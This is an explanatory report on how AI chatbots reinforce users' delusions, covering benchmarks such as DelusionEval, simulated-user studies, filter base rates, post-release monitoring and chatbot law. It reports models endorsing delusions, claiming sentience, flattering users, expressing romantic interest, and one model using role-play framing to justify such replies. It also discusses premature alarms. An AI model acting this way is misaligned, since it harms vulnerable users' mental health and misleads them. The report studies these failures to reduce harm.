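In *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, Dolan (2026) wrongly describes an odds ratio of 26 as meaning that a bad reply is 26 times as likely for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages were poor, the ratio would imply 58% for psychotic messages, about 12 times as many. That would still be a very high failure rate. The free version matters most because only about 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users subscribed.

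Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the study may underestimate the problem because many of the reported cases involved very long conversations.

### Why one message is not enough

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) gives an example that could not appear in a single-message test. Well into a conversation, the user writes only "Of course", apparently accepting an offer to see a map. Gemini 3.1 Pro responds with a map of "the Great Weave", a hidden structure in which "convergence beings" keep the multiverse connected.

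A tester can't use the user's message "Of course" on its own, because it contains no delusion and a chatbot that received it as a first message would probably ask what the user wanted. The chatbot's reply would be harmless if the user were writing a fantasy novel. It is a problem here because the user has come to believe in the structure, which a grader can learn only from the earlier messages. The reply adds new details to that belief, and these become part of the text from which the model writes its next answer.

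Nicholls and colleagues tested how conversation history affects chatbots' replies. A researcher first played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an earlier version of ChatGPT. The team then gave five models the same test messages with none of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or all of it as context, and human raters scored the replies.

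GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were riskier overall and tended to get worse with more context. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were safer and intervened more strongly when given the same context, so a short test would have underestimated the difference between the two groups. But all the context came from one invented conversation, and the results might differ for a user with another delusion.

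### DelusionEval

DelusionEval, published in August 2026, replays 589 excerpts from the real chat logs of 18 affected users, most of them about 20 messages long. A model receives the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The test then discards that reply and continues from the original transcript. Each excerpt was chosen to test one of 16 behaviours, and GPT-5.1 judges whether each reply shows that behaviour.

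The table gives the percentage of replies that showed four of these behaviours. High figures are bad in the first three columns and good in the last.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
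| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Original replies | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

The original replies are a misleading baseline because the researchers selected excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved this way. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of those replies, looks much better when it answers again. It is fairer to compare newer models with GPT-4o's new answers.

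A model can have a low rate of harmful behaviour and still do little to protect users. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from China's Alibaba, endorsed delusions in 9.0% of replies but discouraged self-harm in just 5.7%. A larger Qwen model sometimes justified harmful replies in its written reasoning by treating the conversation as role-play. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love.

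Longer conversations also made GPT-5.4 less safe. Adding 350 earlier messages raised its rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Context made GPT-5.2 Instant safer, but that test was designed differently. Lee's later messages were more obviously delusional, so a model that received the whole conversation had clearer warning signs. DelusionEval adds messages from before the excerpt, and these may be milder than the excerpt itself.

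### Thirty days with a simulated user

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, studied at what point models recognise that a user is becoming ill. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He begins by asking about online privacy. By day 18 he suggests that other people's failure to notice manipulation may prove that it works. On day 21 he starts to wonder whether the chatbot is special, and by day 30 he is asking it to be his ally.

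Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated the messages as ordinary questions about technology or as signs of a mental health problem. The researchers describe four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Models | When the model first described a clinical problem | Advice to step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very early alarm | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | On 28 days |
| Recognition without protection | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | Never |
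| Late or unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | On 0 to 9 days |
| Joining in the delusion | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 fit none of these patterns. They described a clinical problem by days 5 and 6, held that view consistently from about day 10, and advised the man on more than 20 days to step away.

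The GPT-5.1 results show why recognizing a delusion isn't enough. Both models eventually treated the man's beliefs as symptoms but continued to present themselves as his helper. Because the chatbot had become part of the delusion, further conversation could strengthen the belief its replies were meant to correct.

### Have newer models improved?

OpenAI's models have improved a great deal, but not steadily. Jutla's team found no statistical difference between GPT-4o and the paid GPT-5 in August 2025, although OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer. In December, eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) reported that British psychologists were still getting dangerous advice from the free version. Later models did much better in independent tests. GPT-5.2 Instant was in the safer group, and GPT-5.4 endorsed very few delusions.

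Anthropic's Claude models improved sharply between Sonnet 4 and the 4.5 generation, but in DelusionEval, Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the older, smaller Haiku 4.5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still did so in nearly a third of replies. xAI's Grok 4.20 did worst of the recent models on most DelusionEval measures. The newest models in DelusionEval date from the first half of 2026.

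The exact rankings may be unreliable. DelusionEval used an OpenAI model as its judge, and a model might favour replies that resemble its own. OpenAI and Google also helped fund the work. In earlier checks, the judge agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, which is adequate for detecting large differences, such as 1.2% against 62.3%, but not small ones. The test also leaves out the memory features of consumer chatbots, which could make the chatbots behave worse.

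### What the scores leave open

Another weakness of the staged conversations is that the user can't respond to good advice. Sterna's invented man sends the same day 19 message whatever the chatbot told him on day 18. DelusionEval uses real people's words, but those people were answering a different chatbot. A language model can play a user who does respond, as in *SimAI* (2026), a system for simulating vulnerable users. Its developers say that such tests show how the chatbot behaves, not what happens to real patients. Nobody has established that a simulated user changes his mind as a deluded person would.

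No study has shown that models with better scores make fewer people ill. The scores measure behaviour that could plausibly cause harm, much as a flash checker measures light rather than seizures. But the link between flashes and seizures, on which flash limits are based, is better understood than the link between chatbot behaviour and illness.

A chatbot can also challenge people too readily. Claude Haiku 4.5 first advised the man to step away on day 3, after he described a bad night spent worrying about being watched and asked, reasonably, whether companies could track people closely enough to influence their habits. Sterna and colleagues argue that responding this early can cut off the chance to reassure someone and examine the evidence with him. Their study had no comparison script from a healthy person with ordinary privacy worries, so it can't show how often Haiku would raise a false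 alarm.

Even a low false-alarm rate would affect many people. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a chatbot detected all of them but also treated 1% of other users as ill, it would be wrong about roughly 14 people for each one it correctly identified.

Contradicting a delusion often fails to weaken it, as Mehta and colleagues note, and a sudden change of tone might feel like betrayal. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on day 30. The safer models tested by Nicholls and colleagues often responded more gently, admitting that earlier replies had encouraged the belief and using the established relationship to suggest outside help. This seems more likely to keep a frightened person listening, but the researchers tested it only on a fictional user.

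## How a hazard can be found before many people are exposed

Researchers built DelusionEval from the chat logs of people who had already been harmed. How early testers can find a hazard depends on how much of the danger they can measure in the content itself.

| Content | What a tester can check without exposing anyone | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing video | Flash rate, contrast, area and saturated red | The screen, the viewing distance and the viewer's sensitivity |
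| Image computed to shift perception | Its effect on neural networks | Whether people react as the networks do |
| News report of a suicide | Whether it follows the reporting guidelines | The reader's state of mind and attachment to the person who died |
| Frightening idea | Whether the argument for it is sound | Whether a reader will become anxious or obsessed |
| Long chatbot conversation | How the model replies to a given transcript | How the user would react over days or weeks |

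Flashing is the easiest hazard to predict because a checker needs only the video file. The effects of a conversation are the hardest to predict, since they depend on the person, how long they have been talking and whether they have slept. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages, and may become clear only over time.

### Why a clean trial proves little

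The obvious way to look for unknown harms is to try a product on volunteers. Suppose each person has the same probability p of being harmed, and n people take part. The probability that nobody comes to harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no complications. After 300 such operations, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3 in 300, or 1 in 100.

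To rule out a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, a developer would need to test about 30,000 users and find no injuries. In a service with 800 million users, a harm at that rate would affect 80,000 people. Even if all 1,174 participants in the unlimited-viewing experiments on altered images had been asked about symptoms and none had reported any, this would have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 390.

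The rule also assumes that the test users resemble later users, that they use the product for as long, and that the tester notices every injury. A trial of a few days is too short to test for delusions. The Danish student developed mania over eight weeks of using ChatGPT.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback object in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the rule ignores what was known before the trial. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video that passed a flash checker, and nobody has a seizure. The rule allows a rate as high as 1 in 333, although visual triggers cause seizures in at most about 1 person in 4,000. If the video had failed the checker, the same result would not be reassuring, because a group of 1,000 would include a susceptible person only about one time in four or five. Even a very dangerous video would probably cause no seizures in such a trial. Prior knowledge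 helps much less with a new kind of chatbot, because nobody has a good estimate to start from.

Harms that also occur without the product are even harder to detect, because a single case can't show that the product caused it. Suppose 3 in 10,000 people would develop psychosis in a given year anyway, and heavy chatbot use doubled that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 78,000 heavy users and the same number of similar people who aren't heavy users for a year.

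### Measuring the model instead of the user

A developer can generate millions of replies without showing them to anyone, so it is much easier to measure a model's rare behaviour than its users' rare injuries. OpenAI tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, chosen because they are likely to produce bad replies. In October 2025 an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standards in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the version released in August. The failure rate on these tests fell by almost 90%, but OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% in real conversations about mental health. Difficult tests are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a bad reply will reach a user.

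In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate that frequency at OpenAI. They took ordinary ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

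When the real rate of a behaviour later changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. Its estimates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. In the worst error, a form of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model, mainly because many of them hardly changed.

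The team also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour, down to a frequency of about 0.003% of conversations. Something slightly rarer could still happen almost 3,000 times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. The method also generates only one reply, so the user never reacts to it. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found little benefit from simulating more turns, but one more reply might not reveal a delusion that builds up over weeks.

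*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting behaviour too rare to appear in a test. A chatbot's replies vary, so a question that usually gets a safe answer may get a harmful one in 1 of 10,000 attempts. The method estimates this probability, p, for each question in a small set and converts it into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, so the line can be extended to predict the highest scores in a much larger set.

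Researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000. In tests of whether a model would give out dangerous information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but a tenfold error could mean that 800,000 people are affected rather than 80,000. The forecasts assume that real users will ask the same sorts of questions as the testers. Nobody appears to have tried the method on replies that reinforce delusions.

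### The base-rate problem in screening

Instead of predicting hazardous outputs, a company could try to catch them with a filter. Suppose 1 output in 100,000 is hazardous. The filter catches 99% of hazardous outputs (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of safe ones (its specificity). Out of 10 million outputs:

| | Hazardous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 99,999 |
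| Passed | 1 | 9,899,901 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 flags are correct, or about 1 in 1,000. The filter is very good, but there are so many safe outputs that its false flags far outnumber its correct ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 safe output in 100,000. OpenAI compares its difficulty in detecting mental health emergencies to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

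A second filter can help. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 1 in 11 outputs flagged by both would be hazardous. But two language models trained on similar text will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

The same filter's flags would also be correct more often if it screened users instead of messages, because the base rate is higher. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common among weekly users as among messages. Screening users is more intrusive, though, because it means reading many of a person's messages together.

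A filter for conversations is also unlikely to reach 99% accuracy, and probably no one could tell if it did. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. A flash checker doesn't have this problem because engineers can measure brightness.

How many false alarms a company can accept depends on what it does with flagged conversations. Adding a helpline number to a reply does little harm if the user is well. Sending 100,000 private conversations to human reviewers to find 99 hazardous ones would be much harder to defend.

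### Testing on the people most at risk

Trials could be much smaller if they recruited susceptible volunteers. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people overall but 1 in 10 of a known susceptible group, about 30 volunteers from that group would be enough to detect it, instead of 30,000 from the general public. Researchers also have the most reason to protect these people. Excluding them makes the trial safer but may leave no one in it who could react, in which case a finding of no harm would be misleading.

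Epilepsy researchers have found an acceptable way to expose people to a hazard deliberately. To test new medicines, they flash lights at patients with photosensitive epilepsy, following a protocol that Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Löscher describe. Patients give informed consent, and doctors select only those whose brains reliably respond to the flashes with abnormal discharges, called a photoparoxysmal response. Each burst of flashes lasts at most five seconds, with a pause before the next. An EEG runs throughout, and the operator stops the light as soon as generalized discharges appear. Staff watch the patient in person and on video.

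Four patients per dose are usually enough, because each one is known to react and serves as their own comparison. The trials typically take three days: one with a placebo, one with the drug and one to see how long the effect lasts. The volunteers face a small risk, since even brief discharges can come with body jerks. In one study of 36 patients, only about half noticed their own jerks, so asking volunteers how they feel would miss some reactions.

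Doctors can use a flashing light to test people for photosensitivity because the EEG gives an early warning and the reaction normally ends when the light stops. Doctors know of no comparable signal for delusions. A delusion may take weeks to form, the person usually can't recognise it, and it may continue after the conversation ends. It would therefore be very hard to justify testing a flattering chatbot on people at high risk of psychosis.

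Researchers can use models in place of human subjects. Encoding models can predict the brain activity an image will evoke before anyone sees it, but they have not been shown to predict injury. For conversations, the University of Oxford describes SIM-VAIL, a system in which a language model plays users with conditions such as mania, psychosis or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some of these simulated users try to get the chatbot to agree with them or to endorse something risky. Researchers from Oxford, University College London and the UK AI Security Institute ran 810 conversations between 30 simulated users and nine chatbots, and collected more than 90,000 ratings.

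Researchers can safely give simulated users replies that no ethics committee would let them give a patient. But the test is smaller than the number of ratings suggests, because each chatbot had an average of 90 conversations. Even if a chatbot never failed in 90 conversations, its true failure rate with users of this kind could still be as high as about 3%.

### Reports of harm after release

Tests before release will miss some hazards, so someone has to look for harm afterwards. People can easily fail to act on a warning. NHK, for example, did not investigate the illnesses that preceded the Pokémon broadcast.

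Medicines regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, then look for symptoms reported more often than expected with a particular drug. According to MedCity News (2026), the United States had no comparable system for chatbots in April 2026, when the American Medical Association asked Congress to require safety monitoring and adverse-event reporting. Stanford researchers have also called for reporting requirements.

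The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a broader category than "AI-induced psychosis". The broader category would suit a reporting system because doctors could report a suspected harm without first deciding whether the chatbot caused it. They would also need to record which model the patient used and for how long, or nobody could trace a cluster of cases to a particular update. Even then, reports alone would not give a rate of harm.

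Incident databases already exist, but they mostly collect news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify press coverage. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) records several deaths and illnesses as an "incident". OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) gives the same label to the Danish study of nearly 54,000 patients and states that chatbot use "directly led" to harm, although the researchers had found only 38 patients whom it might have harmed.

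A single entry in the OECD's monitor can represent one death, dozens of patients or no known patient. *AI-Generated Content Causes False Memories and Psychological Harm*, for example, concerns research on fake images, and according to its explanation, no specific harmful event had been reported. The monitor is useful for finding out what kinds of harm people are discussing, but counting its entries would not show how common each kind is.

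The press has been doing much of this work. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) reviewed news reports because nobody had yet collected them systematically. Journalists found some cases well before hospital researchers published theirs. But the press is much more likely to report a death or a lawsuit than a patient who stops taking medication.

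### Looking for harm in chats and clinics

Companies can search for problems that users never report. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used Clio, which let them study patterns in chats without reading them. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest for several risks, then grouped similar cases and wrote summaries without identifying details.

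Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. In one group of cases, Claude repeatedly told users they were right about being stalked or persecuted, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In 0.048% of all conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The researchers consider this a minimum, because people may not return to tell the chatbot what happened.

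These are the best published figures of their kind, but the base-rate problem applies to them too. The model rated about 1,140 conversations as severe. If it wrongly labeled just 1 in 2,000 of the other conversations severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be false alarms. In the validation test, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is too loose a standard to rule out such an error. The severe category also includes invented information, so it is not a count of delusions. And because the analysis covers one conversation at a time, it can't detect changes in a person's beliefs over many separate chats.

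The study also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that relies on complaints or approval ratings could therefore miss this hazard completely.

Doctors see the person as well as the conversation, but they see few of the people affected, and only late. The Vanderbilt study began after clinicians noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News. Its results appeared more than two years after the release of GPT-4o. By contrast, when an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT more flattering, OpenAI began to reverse it within days because users could see the flattery.

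Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, also wants psychiatrists to ask patients about their AI use, and to keep asking at later visits. This would take little effort and make the records more reliable, though researchers would have to be careful not to mistake better records for a rise in cases.

### What developers' risk lists cover

People are unlikely to find a hazard that no one has listed as a risk. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents of seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. They found that discrimination, harmful content and factual errors appeared regularly, while threats to cognition and mental health were "distinctly underplayed". Research was similarly uneven, with ten papers on these threats at the leading AI conferences in 2025 and more than 2,000 on AI safety as a whole.

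They suggest several reasons. Companies prioritize risks the law already covers, and have little commercial incentive to encourage people to use their products less. Academic researchers often follow the companies' lead. Some risks are also easier to identify than others, since a slur is visible in a single reply while damage to someone's mental health may develop over many conversations. The last reason is the most persuasive for delusions, because it also explains why the early tests used single messages.

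The gap is probably real but smaller than the count of ten papers suggests. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts for words such as "mental", "emotional" and "addiction". Their published list doesn't include "sycophancy", "delusion" or "psychosis", so they could have missed relevant work on flattering chatbots.

Developers have also begun testing for these hazards. In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to GPT-5's safety documentation with new tests for emotional reliance and for replies to users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI made both part of its standard testing for future models, and has since announced further tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. But a newer ChatGPT feature that retains safety-related context during a conversation so far covers only self-harm and harm to others.

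Common standards have been slower to appear. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) report in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* that the industry had no accepted standard for identifying the hazards of humanlike features. The 30 technology workers in their focus groups relied on partial knowledge instead. The groups met in late 2023, before most of the reported cases of AI-associated delusions, and only a few participants trained models themselves.

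Harm through the senses has received even less attention. The main safety tests for video generators omit flashing, and Chalkidis and Søgaard's survey of neglected risks has no category for it.

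## Restricting hazardous content without unjustified censorship

Once testers have found a hazard, a company or a government can respond with anything from a warning label to a ban. A restriction on content is justified if it meets four conditions:

1. The harm is real and serious.
2. The content causes the harm, rather than merely appearing alongside it.
3. People can tell in advance what the rule forbids.
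4. No milder measure would protect people about as well.

American and European courts both ask versions of these questions, but they weigh the answers differently.

### The test in American and European law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, not private companies. OpenAI can make ChatGPT less flattering, but a state that orders it to do so may have to defend the order in court. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of what it says, which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law can also fail for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits.

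In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to children and struck it down. California claimed that the games harmed children psychologically and relied on studies of aggression. The Court found that these showed at best a correlation with small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. A ban on flattering chatbots would have better evidence of serious harm, but its opponents could still object that the evidence does not prove causation.

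Courts are more lenient towards rules that apply regardless of the message. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court let New York City control the volume of concerts in Central Park because the rule applied no matter what the musicians played. Such a rule must serve a significant government interest and leave people other ways to communicate, but it need not be the least restrictive option. A limit on how fast a video can flash resembles a volume limit, since an animator can tell the same story with slower flashes.

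Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. It allows restrictions that are prescribed by law, pursue a listed aim such as protecting health, and are "necessary in a democratic society". Judges ask whether the measure is proportionate, which includes weighing its benefits against the harm it does to free expression. A rule can therefore fail even if no milder measure would work. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". But it upheld Britain's seizure of a book for schoolchildren, so the European test can be easier for a government to pass than strict scrutiny.

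The difference between a stimulus and an idea matters under both systems. A reader can examine an argument, hear the other side and reject it, but neither reasoning nor a broadcast reply can protect a photosensitive viewer from a flash. Limiting the flash takes nothing from public debate, whereas suppressing the argument prevents people from finding out whether it is sound. Suicide reporting lies between these cases because people can imitate a suicide without being persuaded of anything, but the public has a legitimate interest in the news.

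### Bostrom's warning about suppression

Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can do harm, but he wrote that often "the best response is no response". Ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater than those of knowledge. For cases that do require action, he listed several alternatives to suppression, including choosing a better format or context. If the danger comes from partial knowledge, the best remedy may be more information.

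Bostrom gives several reasons for caution about restricting information. Trying to hide information can draw attention to it, as when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* and helped make a dull book a bestseller. Restrictions have also often served special interests. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets use them for personal advancement and so come to see publication as a threat.

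Bostrom also describes a *norm hazard*, in which each convenient exception to fragile norms of truth-seeking makes the next one easier to excuse. He points out that this may be the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free speech, and that this reason itself relies on a claim about an information hazard.

This warning applies most directly to restrictions on ideas. A broadcaster that slows the flashing in a video doesn't weaken anyone's habit of telling the truth. But the point about special interests also applies to safety rules for chatbots, because a company could label embarrassing test results a "hazard" to keep them private.

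### Warnings and settings

A warning is the mildest restriction because it removes nothing. Psychologists have tested trigger warnings, which are notices that a text or film may bring back memories of trauma. In *Helping or Harming?* (2020), Jones, Bellet and McNally randomly assigned 451 trauma survivors to read distressing literary passages with or without warnings. The warnings did not reduce anxiety, even for people whose trauma matched the passage, and they made survivors more likely to see trauma as central to their identity.

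*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled the existing experiments. Warnings made people feel worse before they saw the material and didn't make them feel better once they saw it. Warnings also didn't reliably lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances made them more likely to look at it.

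These trials measured distress, so they provide little evidence about flash warnings, which can help people who know they are photosensitive avoid a seizure by leaving the room. The trials are more relevant to warnings about disturbing ideas. A label such as "this argument may harm you" could frighten the anxious readers it was meant to protect and attract others.

State laws on companion chatbots require another kind of warning, a reminder that the user is talking to an AI. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), the reminders are typically required every three hours, though some states require them hourly for minors. They might help someone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person, but are unlikely to help someone who believes that an AI has become conscious, because that person already knows it is an AI. Ms. A, the patient who thought ChatGPT could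 put her in touch with her dead brother, already understood how language models work.

Settings go further, because they change what people see. Apple's option to dim flashing video and TikTok's option to block it leave other viewers unaffected, but they help only people who know they need them. A chatbot could offer similar settings to people with bipolar disorder. While well, they could set a nightly cut-off, turn off the chatbot's memory and require a delay of several days before anyone could undo these choices. Bostrom recommends this kind of restraint to people who expect to become more susceptible, and it is hard to call it censorship when the user chooses it. No trial appears to have tested whether it prevents relapses.

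### Design duties and age limits

A design duty makes the developer responsible for how the product behaves. California was one of the first states to impose such duties on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human-like relationship. Under its SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, operators must disclose that the chatbot isn't human, have a protocol for mental health crises, and give minors extra protection, such as breaks and a block on sexual content (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

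Other states soon followed, and MultiState lists eleven with such laws by mid-2026. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

California and New York then went beyond reminders and crisis protocols. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family sued OpenAI. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). On 28 October, New York's governor signed a ban on "unsafe" chatbot features for minors (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The statutory texts are in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *S.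 9051--B* (2026).

| | California, SB 1119 | New York, S. 9051-B |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Flattery of minors | Reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery | Ban on flattery or sycophancy |
| Memory | Off by default, except for safety and some other uses | No use of personal or health information from earlier sessions, or from over 12 hours ago |
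| Time limits | One hour per session and two hours a day by default | None |
| Checks before release | Risk assessment | None |
| Enforcement | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | Attorney general, with penalties up to $25,000 per violation |

California's approach fits the evidence better than New York's. It requires operators to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, reduce the risks they find, and submit to independent audits. It also allows appropriate praise. New York's wording could cover a chatbot that accurately tells a 12-year-old her essay is excellent.

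New York's memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. Suppose a 15-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks an ambiguous question on Tuesday. The rule appears to forbid the chatbot from using what he said on Monday, and it contains no exception for safety. By contrast, California's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe.

SB 1119 deletes the duties that SB 243 imposed towards known minors, apparently from January 2027, but most of the new duties do not begin until six months later. The crisis protocol for all users remains in force.

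Both laws focus on children, but the patients in the detailed case reports of AI-associated delusions were adults. California lets operators that don't determine users' ages give everyone the protections meant for children, which would cover such adults. Otherwise, adults get little beyond disclosures and crisis protocols.

Age limits also burden adults, who may have to prove that they aren't children. In New York, operators must offer at least one method that doesn't require government ID or that keeps the user anonymous. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites under a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, relying on the states' established power to keep sexual material from children. That reasoning may not extend to a chatbot used mostly for homework. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected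 to another California law signed the same day, which restricts "addictive" social media features for under-16s. It argued that the law would in effect ban them from social media and cut them off from essential information.

The DelusionEval results suggest that design duties are feasible, because GPT-5.4 rarely endorsed a delusion. It is still unknown how many illnesses such a legal duty would prevent.

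### Liability and the Garcia ruling

Lawsuits let a court examine one person's injury instead of writing a rule for everyone. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She blamed his conversations with a character on the company's app, Character.AI. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims.

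On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". This left the question open, although headlines described it as a finding that chatbots have no free-speech rights. She also ruled that the company could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", as Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reports.

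Free-speech advocates criticized the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that a chatbot's answers to a user's questions look very much like speech. The critics are right that denying all protection would be dangerous, since a state could dictate how chatbots discuss its governor. But giving every reply the same protection as a novel could leave a family with no remedy, even if the company had ignored a known defect. Courts could avoid both results by protecting the output in general while allowing claims about negligent design, such as training a chatbot to keep distressed users talking.

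No appeals court resolved the matter. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google settled several cases in January 2026, including Garcia's in Florida, according to AlgeriaTech.

OpenAI now faces many more suits. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself. In July a Californian with bipolar disorder sued, alleging that the chatbot deepened his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

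On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed their own complaints. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that their main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. This may avoid much of the free-speech problem, because the law gives companies little protection for misleading customers. The states would have to prove that OpenAI's safety claims were deceptive, but they would not have to prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect a particular ChatGPT reply.

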